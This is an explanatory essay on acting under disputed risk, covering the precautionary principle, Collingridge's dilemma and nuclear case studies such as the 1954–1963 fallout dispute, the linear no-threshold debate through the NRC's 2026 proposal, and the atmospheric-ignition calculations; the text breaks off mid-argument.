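# Precautionary Action When Experts Disagree: Nuclear Weapons and Other High-Risk Fields

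## What it means to act on a disputed risk

A precautionary measure is a restriction or safeguard adopted before the evidence of harm is settled. For example, a government might ban a chemical based on a few animal studies, a health agency might vaccinate people against an epidemic that has not arrived, or several states might agree to stop testing a weapon while physicians still disagree about what the tests do to people. Milder steps, such as a warning label or an extra round of safety tests, also count.

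*The precautionary principle*, a research paper for the European Parliament (Bourguignon, 2015), distinguishes precaution from prevention, which deals with dangers whose effects and probabilities are already known. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* likewise applies precaution where a threat is plausible but the evidence is thin, or where experts disagree about the nature or scale of the harm.

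Much of the case for acting early comes from dangers that regulators were slow to address. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* (2020) gives the example of asbestos and lung disease. Regulators disregarded the danger because no causal link had been proven, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. The case against acting early is that precautions cost money, deny people useful things and occasionally cause deaths.

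### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker facing a disputed risk can err in two ways, by acting against a danger that turns out not to be real or by waiting when the danger is real.

| | The danger is real | The danger is absent or negligible |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | The measure prevents or reduces the harm, at a price | False alarm: people pay for the measure and get no protection from it |
| **Wait** | Missed warning: the harm occurs, perhaps irreversibly | Nobody pays and nobody suffers |

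Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a missed warning a type II error. With the evidence fixed, a regulator who demands stronger proof before acting reduces false alarms only by accepting more missed warnings. Ahteensuu (2022), in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle in the Risk Management*, points out that aiming to avoid false alarms puts the burden of proof on those who suspect harm, while aiming to avoid missed warnings puts it on those who impose the risk.

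The two errors are harder to count afterwards than they appear in the table. A missed warning leaves victims who can be counted, but a false alarm may leave only a ban that seems to have worked. Once an activity is banned, it produces no further data about whether it was dangerous.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that somebody had described as regulatory overreaction. They counted a case as a false alarm only if an authority had imposed a measure and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk was absent. Four cases met both conditions: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern leaf corn blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain. In another third, the science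 was still unsettled. Most of the rest had never led to regulation, or involved some other hazard or a trade of one risk for another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had already objected that the criteria in an earlier publication of the same count labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". The open cases also don't count as false alarms, even though people keep paying for the measures while the science remains unsettled. The 88 cases are not a random sample of precautions, since most came from a handful of critical books. The count is good evidence that many favourite examples of overreaction are poor examples, but it cannot show how often precautions are mistaken.

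### What "the experts disagree" can mean

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. An insurer can measure the chance of a house fire because there are many houses and many fires. When a situation is nearly unique, there is no group of similar cases to calculate a frequency from, so any probability is somebody's opinion.

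Disagreement among experts puts a decision maker in a different position from shared uncertainty, even when the estimates span the same range. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, illustrate this with two advisers who estimate the chance that a major hurricane will hit New Orleans in the next fifty years. The advisers may both say one in two, or both say the chance is somewhere between one in four and three in four. Or one may be sure it is one in four while the other is just as sure it is three in four.

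Professional insurers respond differently to a risk when experts don't agree on a single probability for it. Cabantous and colleagues asked American insurers to price cover for 1,000 homes, with $100,000 in claims for each home that a flood, hurricane or fire severely damaged. In one version, two modelling firms agreed that the probability of damage was 1 percent. In another, they agreed on a range from 0.5 to 2 percent. In a third, one firm gave 0.5 percent and the other 2 percent. Without an agreed single figure, the insurers wanted premiums 25 to 30 percent higher for a one-year contract than when the firms agreed on 1 percent. Simple averaging could account for much of that increase, because the midpoint of 0.5 and 2 percent is 1.25 percent, a quarter above the agreed figure.

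When the firms contradicted each other, the insurers charged 8.5 percent more for floods and 13.9 percent more for hurricanes than when the firms shared a vague range. For house fires, on which insurers have plenty of data, they charged 8.3 percent less. Averaging cannot explain these differences. Cabantous and colleagues had expected insurers to dislike contradiction, on the theory that people take a shared range as a sign that the question is hard and a contradiction as a sign that at least one adviser is incompetent.

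Competent people can contradict each other because they have framed the problem differently. One may ask whether a technology is safe, another whether it is worse than what people use now, and both may answer their own question correctly. *Keep it complex* (2010), by Stirling, a British specialist in science policy, illustrates this by comparing 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many of the studies reported tiny margins of error, or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and could justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

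Stirling proposed that advisory committees publish competing judgments with the reasons for each, as the Bank of England's interest-rate committee does, instead of negotiating a single answer. Civil servants told him that results in this form on genetically modified crops would be "absolutely no use", but the minister concerned, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. Stirling also identified a condition he called ignorance, in which nobody has yet thought of the harm, and which no such exercise can fully cure. For example, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had seemed inert and benign.

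Whether to wait depends partly on why the experts disagree. Waiting can help if they have different data, because they may agree once they share it. But experts who disagree about what counts as acceptable harm may still disagree ten years later.

### The precautionary principle and the burden of proof

Lawmakers have tried to set rules in advance for what may or must be done when a risk is uncertain. The precautionary principle, a family of such rules, began as the *Vorsorgeprinzip* ("foresight principle") in German air-pollution law in the 1970s. As Bourguignon recounts, it spread through agreements on the ozone layer and the North Sea, and entered the European Union's Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and the French constitution in 2005.

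The standard weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". This does little more than rule out one excuse for delay. A government can still decline to take a measure it finds too expensive for what it achieves.

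The usual example of the strong form came six years later from a much smaller gathering. In January 1998, thirty-two scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened them, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). When an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", the operative passage calls for precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The activity's proponent, "rather than the public", should bear the burden of proof. The passage does not require the damage to be serious or irreversible, and it does not mention cost-effectiveness.

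Suppose a company wants to sell a new solvent. Under a conventional rule, a regulator who wants to stop the sale must show by normal scientific standards that the solvent does harm. Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, the regulator still has to make a case, but a reasonable suspicion of harm can be enough. Under the strong form, the company must show that the solvent is safe before selling it. The philosopher Neil Manson, whom Ahteensuu quotes, calls the weak form "burden-removing" and the strong form "burden-adding".

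Nobody could meet the strong demand if it were taken literally because, as Ahteensuu notes, it requires proof that no harmful consequence of any kind exists. Tests can only rule out harms that someone thought to test for. Austria came close to the literal version in its early policy on genetically modified crops, when the responsible minister demanded in a television interview that any risk be excluded. A workable strong rule has to specify which harms the proponent must investigate and how much confidence is enough, as the rules for approving new medicines do.

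The labels "weak" and "strong" are also ambiguous. Ahteensuu finds writers using them for four contrasts: whether precaution needs any scientific evidence, who carries the burden of proof, whether precaution is optional or compulsory, and whether its costs count. A rule can be strong in one sense and weak in another. Bourguignon instead distinguishes three versions of the principle. In the weakest, uncertainty does not justify inaction; in the middle one, it justifies action; in the strongest, it obliges the authorities to regulate until somebody proves that there is no hazard. Rio is an example of the weakest version. Wingspread is closer to the strongest, though it also asks decision makers to examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action". According to *Precautions & nature*, critics complain that the principle, taken seriously, ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction,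 and every step in between".

### Collingridge's dilemma

These texts cover proof at length and timing much less. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem of timing. Early on, when people could still control a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

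People often learn about a technology's effects late, because many of them appear only at scale, after the technology has become part of daily life. The technology also becomes harder to control over time. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone. By the time the harms appear, firms, workers and customers have a stake in keeping the technology, and they resist attempts to control it.

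The dilemma makes waiting riskier than it appears in the table. A regulator who waits for better evidence may get it only after losing the means to act on it.

Experience since 1980 refutes the bleakest reading of Collingridge's argument, that control always comes too early or too late. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of car exhaust, where regulators made cars cleaner after manufacturers had put millions of dirty ones on the road. The engines changed, but regulators already knew the chemistry of the pollutants, so they had less to learn. Civil aviation and civil nuclear power have also done better than the argument would predict, because their dangers arise in a limited number of closely watched systems, where engineers can add layers of protection so that one failure does not become a catastrophe. The article adds that late correction works only if no sudden collapse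 or irreversible loss occurs before regulators act.

Collingridge's remedies were meant to keep mistakes correctable. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and preventing any one technology from becoming entrenched. A system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few huge units that depend on specialised infrastructure.

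### Why nuclear weapons are the leading case

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, uranium or plutonium. Each split releases neutrons that split more nuclei, and the chain reaction is over in about a millionth of a second. A fusion bomb, also called a hydrogen or thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission bomb to compress and heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei join, which releases far more energy. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 had the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT. The largest American hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, was about a thousand times as powerful. States test bombs to learn whether a design works and what the explosion does to its surroundings. They have conducted more than 2,000 tests since 1945, about a quarter of them in the atmosphere. Atmospheric tests produce fallout, radioactive material that later descends from the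 air.

Nuclear war poses the problem of disputed risk more sharply than most hazards, because it could kill hundreds of millions of people and there is almost no evidence from which to estimate how likely that is. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, both times in the same week and against a country that had none. The chance of a nuclear war is therefore uncertain in Frank Knight's strict sense, meaning that its probability can't be measured, and people must decide what to do without waiting for more examples.

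From 1947, the United States Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both producing nuclear weapons and radiation safety. It therefore had reason to find its own tests acceptable, and it controlled much of the evidence. Many of its internal papers have since become public, so historians can compare what officials told the public with what advisers told those officials.

Secrecy and military rivalry also make nuclear weapons an unusual case. Scientists outside the government often could not check official estimates, and some disputes that seemed to be about physics or biology arose partly because people had seen different documents. Rivalry meant that restraint could leave a country open to attack, a danger that regulators of food additives rarely have to consider. A country that gave up a weapon could not be sure that its rival had done the same, so each side could describe building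 the bomb as the cautious choice.

The principal nuclear episodes, in order of date, are these:

- **1942–1946:** Physicists in the American bomb programme calculate whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.
- **1949–1950:** The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers oppose a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and President Truman orders work on the weapon to continue.
- **1954:** The American Castle Bravo test drops fallout on inhabited islands in the Pacific and on a Japanese fishing boat.
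- **1954–1963:** Scientists argue in public over how many people fallout from weapons tests will harm.
- **1958–1961:** The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observe a moratorium on nuclear tests.
- **1962:** The United States and the Soviet Union confront each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba.
- **1963:** The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.
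- **1983:** American scientists publish calculations that smoke from a nuclear war could bring on a "nuclear winter".
- **1996:** The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opens for signature.
- **2011:** Japanese authorities evacuate the area around the damaged Fukushima Daiichi power station.

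## Working out what the experts disagree about: the fallout dispute

From 1954 to 1963, scientists argued in public over whether fallout from nuclear weapons tests was killing people. Their estimates of the death toll ranged from zero to hundreds of thousands, often based on much the same radiation doses. A decision maker who hears such conflicting testimony can start by asking what would resolve the disagreement.

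| What the experts disagree about | How to recognise it | Example from the fallout dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Measured facts | An instrument or a count could settle it | How much radioactive strontium is in people's bones? |
| Models used beyond the data | The experts agree where there are data and part company where there are none | Does a very small dose cause cancer? |
| Values | They would still disagree if they accepted the same numbers | May a state impose a tiny risk on people who gain nothing from it? |
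| Trust in the source | They would believe the same number from somebody else | Can the Atomic Energy Commission judge its own tests? |

Most disputes involve disagreements about both facts and values. Better monitoring could show how much strontium children were absorbing, but not whether Japanese fishermen should bear a risk for the sake of American security.

### From Bravo to the reports of 1956

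On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb was much more powerful than its designers had predicted, and within hours radioactive coral dust was falling on inhabited islands to the east. The 64 people on Rongelap received roughly 175 roentgens each before the US Navy evacuated them two days later. Many of them vomited, and in the following weeks they developed skin burns and lost hair. The dust also fell on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23, whose radio operator died that September.

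(Scientists of the time measured doses in roentgens, rads and rems, which are nearly interchangeable for X-rays and gamma rays. A hundred rems make one sievert, the modern unit, so one rem is 10 millisieverts.)

Nobody disputed that doses as high as Rongelap's made people ill. The argument was about whether fallout harmed everyone else. A hydrogen bomb throws part of its debris into the stratosphere, and the debris comes down all over the world for years, giving billions of people a very small dose each. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), said the radiation from the tests was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way".

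Strauss's statement angered Alfred Sturtevant, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout* (Caron, 2003), a history of the Caltech biologists' part in the dispute, recounts his reply in a public address in June 1954. Geneticists had known since 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies in proportion to the dose. Sturtevant argued that the same must hold for people, that successive doses add up, and that there is "almost certainly no threshold value", meaning no dose too small to do damage. He thought, however, that nobody could yet use the fly results to estimate the number of human victims. He disputed Strauss's factual claim but treated whether to test as a separate question, and allowed that the gains from testing might be worth the risk.

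Among other things, the scientists lacked basic measurements of fallout. In a memo of November 1955, Sturtevant's colleague Edward Lewis complained that the best published fallout figures left out the periods when tests were under way and gave detail only for the northeastern United States. The AEC had collected fallout on strips of gummed paper when it could have taken direct readings with radiation meters. Lewis could not work out the average American's total dose from these data.

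In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences and the British Medical Research Council each published a review of radiation's effects. Both dealt mainly with inherited damage and had almost nothing on cancer caused by fallout. Richard Doll, a British epidemiologist who was studying radiation at the time, later recalled the reports making it clear that no one could yet quantify the risks.

Distrust was already growing. In 1955 the AEC had kept Hermann Muller, who won a Nobel Prize for the 1927 discovery, from speaking at a United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Its stated reason was that his paper mentioned Hiroshima. Muller sat in the audience during the session on genetic effects and received a standing ovation.

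Critics have since questioned the geneticists' motives too. *Motives for pushing a no-threshold dose radiation risk model (LNT) in 1955-56* (Adams, 2014) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which the toxicologist Edward Calabrese uses private letters to argue that some members of the Academy's genetics panel exaggerated the risks to promote their own research. If he is right, that is a reason to check the panel's work, but such motives would not show that small doses are harmless. The later case for cancer risk rests mostly on human data that the panel did not have.

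### Lewis's line

Lewis supplied the missing estimate. His paper "Leukemia and Ionizing Radiation", published in Science on 17 May 1957, compared four groups: survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, adults treated with X-rays for arthritis of the spine, infants irradiated for an enlarged thymus gland, and American radiologists, who had absorbed small doses throughout their careers. Other researchers had already tabulated leukaemia among the survivors by distance from the explosion. Lewis added dose estimates so that the groups could be compared, and arrived at about two extra cases of leukaemia a year per million people for each rad.

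In the 1955 memo he had thought it unlikely that leukaemia would rise in a straight line with dose, and had assumed a straight line only "for discussion purposes". By 1957 he had two arguments for it. The first was that the risk per rad was similar for the radiologists, who had received their doses slowly, and the bomb survivors, who had received theirs in an instant, which suggested that only the total dose mattered. The second was that if leukaemia begins with a mutation in a single body cell, it should rise in proportion to dose, as mutations in fruit flies did from as little as 25 roentgens.

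Neither argument was backed by data at the doses in dispute. Lewis had only one small set of data below 100 rem, while fallout was giving Americans perhaps a thousandth of a roentgen a year. Extending his line to zero produces what is now called the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. The AEC's doctors assumed a threshold, by analogy with ordinary poisons, since the body can deal with one sleeping pill a night for a month but not with thirty at once. According to Caron, they had no evidence that radiation behaves the same way.

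Graham DuShane, the editor of Science, announced in the same issue that deaths from any increase in fallout could now be calculated "within narrow limits". George Beadle, who headed Caltech's biology division, was more careful. He wrote that year that the human data fitted either a straight line or a threshold at low doses. His description still applies at doses as small as those from worldwide fallout.

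### How both sides could be right

Suppose weapons tests give 1 millisievert to each of 3 billion people, roughly the world's population in 1960. A common modern estimate of the risk of fatal cancer is 5 percent per sievert. On the linear model, each person's risk is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. Across 3 billion people, that is 150,000 deaths. If there is a threshold above that dose, the individual risk and the number of deaths are both zero.

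An official and a protester may therefore agree about the dose, the model and the arithmetic, even if the official calls the risk to any one person tiny and the protester says that the tests will kill 150,000 people. Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, preferred to cite the individual risk. He compared exposure to fallout with living in a brick house, since some clays are slightly radioactive. Linus Pauling, a Caltech chemist and Nobel laureate, preferred to cite the total number of deaths. Using a draft of Lewis's paper, he estimated that one British bomb with 5 megatons of fission would cause 1,000 deaths from leukaemia.

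The time period people use also matters. Time's *The Atom* reported Pauling's estimate that a single 50-megaton bomb would lead to 400,000 defective or stillborn babies over 6,000 years, and added that this came to slightly more than one a week.

The zero in the threshold calculation depends on the threshold being higher than a person's total radiation dose, including the dose from fallout. Everyone already receives radiation from rocks, cosmic rays and medical X-rays, and if damage accumulates, as Sturtevant held, these doses count toward the threshold too. A threshold of 2 millisieverts would not protect someone who had already received 3. Beadle stated the condition correctly in 1957, when he said there was little to worry about if the threshold exceeded background, medical radiation and fallout combined.

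Counting cancer deaths could not have settled the dispute. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood). An extra risk of 1 in 20,000 would raise that rate to 20.005 percent. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a study would need about a billion exposed people and a billion unexposed people to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

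Libby had argued that if small doses caused cancer, high-altitude cities such as Denver, where cosmic radiation is about twice as strong as at sea level, would have epidemics. He had looked for an "obvious increase" in leukaemia or bone cancer and found none. But the linear model does not predict an obvious increase, so finding none was weak evidence against it.

### The hearings of 1957

A subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held eight days of hearings on fallout between 27 May and 7 June 1957. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, wanted to separate what scientists knew from what they did not. Lewis testified on 3 June. Asked how many Americans would die each year of leukaemia caused by fallout, he said about ten if fallout continued at the 1957 rate. He put the present number at one to three, because the material had yet to build up. A thousandth of a roentgen a year for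 thirty years comes to 0.03 roentgens, which at Lewis's rate causes about ten cases a year among 170 million people, matching his larger figure.

Lewis acknowledged the gap in his data and told the committee that, in the absence of other information, "the only prudent course" was to assume that the line continued downwards. That is a recommendation about how to act under uncertainty, and someone could accept it while believing that a threshold probably exists.

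Jacob Furth, the president of the American Association for Cancer Research, had studied leukaemia for almost thirty years. In a written statement, he called the no-threshold claim "mere speculation" and said that the reported experiments on leukaemia pointed to a threshold. Hardin Jones, of the University of California's Radiation Laboratory, thought Lewis's estimate might be too low.

Shields Warren, a pathologist who had run the AEC's biology and medicine division, presented Furth's statement and made the same case himself. Under questioning he granted that it was "a fair and reasonable assumption" that natural radiation causes some leukaemia, but he would not accept it as established. Senator Clinton Anderson then asked whether the official safe level for strontium-90 was an educated guess too. Warren first said it was not, then said it was.

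The exchange showed that both sides were guessing about the effects of low doses, and that the AEC had been presenting its guess as the default. Caron concludes that defenders of testing often demanded stronger evidence from those who urged caution than they had for their own assurances. The transcript supports this, but other parts of Caron's account depend on Lewis's recollections decades later, including his belief that the AEC had prompted two scientists at its laboratories to attack his paper.

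Congress got little closer to knowing whether there was a threshold. The subcommittee did, however, rename the AEC's unit for measuring strontium-90, from the misleading "sunshine unit" to the "strontium unit".

### Pauling, Teller and the test ban

The dispute over values became explicit in an exchange of open letters that spring. Albert Schweitzer, the medical missionary and Nobel peace laureate, had appealed on the radio for an end to testing, arguing that it harmed the whole world's health for the sake of a few nations' security. Libby replied that people accept risks "as payment for our pleasures, our comforts, and our material progress", and that a small risk from tests was better than the "terrible risk" of abandoning the defence effort. Harrison Brown, a Caltech geochemist who had worked on the wartime bomb project, answered that the advocates of testing should carry the burden of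 proof. Brown calculated that several more decades of tests at the 1957 rate would raise the incidence of leukaemia by half a percent, a figure Libby could have accepted without changing his mind.

Beadle noticed that opinions about the biological hazards of testing tended to follow opinions about war. He wrote that people who thought a nuclear build-up would prevent war were inclined to dismiss the hazards, while those who thought it would cause war were tempted by "arguments that sound scientific but are not".

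In May 1957 Pauling launched a petition for an international agreement to stop tests, which eventually gathered 11,021 signatures from 49 countries. It gave his critics an example of a scientist stating a disputed claim as fact, because it asserted that each added amount of radiation damages human health. When he sent the first 2,000 names to President Eisenhower on 4 June, he wrote that experts were in "essentially unanimous agreement" on the general size of the effects, although Furth had contradicted Lewis before Congress the previous day. Beadle, who shared many of Pauling's worries, thought scientists who made political appeals should say they were giving private opinions.

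Pauling's best-known opponent was Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. The two debated on a San Francisco television station on 20 February 1958. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* describes this as the first televised debate over nuclear weapons. Teller said that nobody had demonstrated damage from such small doses with good statistics, that there might be none, and that a little radiation might even be beneficial. He was right that good statistics were lacking, but that was an equally good reason to doubt any assurance that the doses were harmless. He also argued that the United States needed tests to keep up with the Soviet Union and to develop "clean" bombs with less fallout, a military argument that did not depend on radiation biology.

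Meanwhile, the health argument was gaining public support. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, founded in 1957, made fallout its main argument for a test ban and grew to 150 chapters. Women Strike for Peace joined the campaign in 1961. When President Kennedy presented the test ban treaty on television in July 1963, he conceded that the number of children with cancer or leukaemia from fallout might seem statistically small, but said this was "not a statistical issue". This was Schweitzer's argument, and it did not depend on whether risk rose in proportion to radiation dose, as Lewis had proposed.

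Health fears were one of several reasons for the treaty, along with the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and the hope of slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. Those fears help explain why the treaty banned the tests that spread fallout around the world but allowed testing to continue underground. Teller's side therefore kept most of what it wanted.

### Later estimates of the harm

The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation later found that the world's average dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts for the year, roughly a twentieth of what people receive from natural sources. American government scientists estimated in 2005 that fallout from all countries' tests would eventually cause about 11,000 cancer deaths among people who had lived in the United States since 1951. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a group that campaigns against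 the weapons, calculated in 1991 that fallout would cause 430,000 cancer deaths worldwide by 2000 and 2.4 million in the end. The final total is much larger than the figure for 2000 mainly because it includes deaths from radioactive carbon, which will keep giving people tiny doses for thousands of years.

Nobody counted these deaths. The estimates all come from multiplying doses by a risk per unit of dose, as Pauling did, so they cannot show that he was right. Anyone who rejected the linear model in 1957 would have the same reason to reject these estimates. In the Marshall Islands, however, doses on the worst-hit atolls were high enough for doctors to find an excess of thyroid disease by examining the islanders.

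### The low-dose dispute in 2026

Official reviews have mostly sided with Lewis. In 2005 a committee of the US National Research Council judged that "the most reasonable shape is a line through the origin" (Davidson 2005, *Radiation*). The committee put the risk about a third above American regulators' figure at the time, 8.46 cancers per 10,000 people exposed to 10 millisieverts.

Some researchers still disagree. *Advances in the Current Understanding of How Low-Dose Radiation Affects the Cell* cites studies on both sides, including work suggesting that small doses trigger protective mechanisms in cells, an effect known as hormesis. *Addressing Risk Perceptions of Low-Dose Radiation Exposure* goes further and finds no evidence that radiation causes cancer "at any dose below the threshold dose" for lasting harm. That wording assumes that a threshold exists, which is the point in dispute.

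The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited the AEC's regulatory work, has openly used the linear model as a policy choice. When it last overhauled its radiation standards, in 1991, it said that effects at very low doses were "not firmly established" and adopted the model because it saw no convincing evidence for a threshold. In 2015 it received three petitions to drop the model, based partly on claims of hormesis. It rejected them in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021).

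On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and the rule based on it, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The order described both as lacking a "sound scientific basis". It also set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. In March 2026, E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* reported, citing unnamed sources, that a draft would discard both the linear model and ALARA.

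The NRC's July 2026 proposal kept the model and discarded only ALARA. The agency found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for regulatory use. It also cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that a threshold, if there is one, is no higher than 10 millisieverts. That is well below the 50 millisieverts a year that American workers may receive, so the NRC could not set a worker limit at a level known to be harmless. But the analysis does not settle whether 1 millisievert is harmful, so the fallout estimate could still be 150,000 or zero.

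The agency objects to ALARA mostly because of its cost. It argues that operators and inspectors have come to treat "reasonably achievable" as "achievable", which leads to heavy spending to avoid minute doses. Under the replacement described in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), workers who might receive more than 1 millisievert a year would need training, employers would have to monitor those who might receive more than 5, and operators could decline further protection that costs too much. The example given is $5,200 per person-rem, meaning one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. At a 5 percent risk of death per sievert, that values preventing one death at about $10 million. The figure makes sense only under the linear model, because if doses below some threshold were harmless, any money spent to avoid them would be wasted.

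Zhang quotes a professional body, the American Nuclear Society, making the same complaint about how ALARA works in practice. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says the change has no technical or practical basis and accuses the government of serving companies that stand to profit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). Dose limits would generally stay the same, though the agency could allow higher ones case by case.

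The NRC's decision to keep the linear model is more credible than the same decision from an agency with nothing at stake, because the White House had pressed for the opposite result. The NRC's case against ALARA lacks this added credibility, and the agency estimates in its draft analysis that the industry's measurable savings would be only about $9.5 million a year. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees. Public comment on the NRC's proposal closed on 31 August, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 17 February 2027 as the date for the final rule.

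### The missile defence inquiry

A professional society later tried to check expert testimony from the 1969 US Senate debate over Safeguard, a system of interceptor missiles meant partly to protect American Minuteman missiles in their silos. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who opposed the system, calculated that about a quarter of the Minutemen would survive a Soviet attack without it. Albert Wohlstetter, a University of Chicago strategist who supported Safeguard, estimated about 5 percent. Much of the gap came from different assumptions, such as how much blast a silo could withstand, how powerful the Soviet warheads were, and whether the Soviet Union could replace missiles that failed on launch.

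Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, whose members apply mathematics to military and industrial decisions, to examine the experts' conduct. A committee of the society audited the testimony and public statements about how vulnerable Minuteman missiles were, and published its findings in September 1971. The committee largely agreed with Wohlstetter, and faulted Rathjens and two other opponents, Jerome Wiesner and Steven Weinberg, for errors and misleading analysis.

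The three had refused to take part. They replied that the society had no right to judge them, and that it had singled out one calculation while ignoring the larger question of whether Safeguard would work. They thought the exact survival rate hardly mattered, because the system could make a difference only against a narrow range of attacks, and the Soviet Union could overwhelm it by building more missiles. Some of the society's members also objected to the inquiry.

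The committee was right that a silo's resistance to blast is a matter of fact and that a witness who gets it wrong should be corrected. But a senator could have accepted every correction and still voted against Safeguard, believing it would fail or provoke a larger Soviet build-up. The audit also came too late to inform the main vote in August 1969, when the Senate split evenly on an amendment to stop the system and Vice President Agnew voted against the amendment.

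## Calculating whether the worst case can happen: atmospheric ignition

In the fallout dispute, scientists could examine people who had received large doses. They can't collect data that way on an explosion that might destroy the world, because nobody would survive a bad result. They can only check beforehand by calculation. They usually assume the worst about everything unknown and see whether the calculation still rules out the disaster.

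In the 1940s, American physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere by setting off runaway fusion of the nitrogen in the air. They correctly concluded that it would not. It is less clear how much confidence their calculations justified before the first test.

### What the physicists knew before the first test

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller already hoped to use the heat of a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He asked whether the same heat might ignite the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, and if each fusion heated its surroundings enough to cause another, the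 reaction could spread around the world.

Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago part of the bomb project and was on holiday there. Meanwhile Bethe, who had worked out how the sun fuses hydrogen, examined whether nitrogen nuclei could get close enough together to react. Nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged. A nitrogen nucleus has seven protons and a hydrogen nucleus has one, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance. In a 1991 interview printed in the journalist John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and quickly persuading Teller and Oppenheimer.

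Konopinski then made fuller calculations at Los Alamos. Bethe said that by the first nuclear test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945, he was completely certain the air would not ignite. He worried instead that a component he had helped design would fail. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, thought for an instant that it had caught fire, because the flash lasted much longer than he expected.

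Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the question in 1943, but never published it. The detailed argument available today is LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which they wrote with Cloyd Marvin and dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. The wartime reasoning was probably similar, but LA-602 cannot show how complete it was in July 1945.

Teller thought the case had become stronger since the test. In October 1945 he told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had then relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a motive to make the earlier test look riskier. But the physicists did lack an important measurement, as nobody had experimental data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

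### The argument of LA-602

Fusion can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared the two rates over a range of temperatures. Where they were unsure of the physics, they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers".

They first estimated how much energy fusion could release. Nitrogen posed the main danger because the nuclei of oxygen and the other main constituents of air are more stable and yield little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse in several ways, and they assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy released when the products are magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus).

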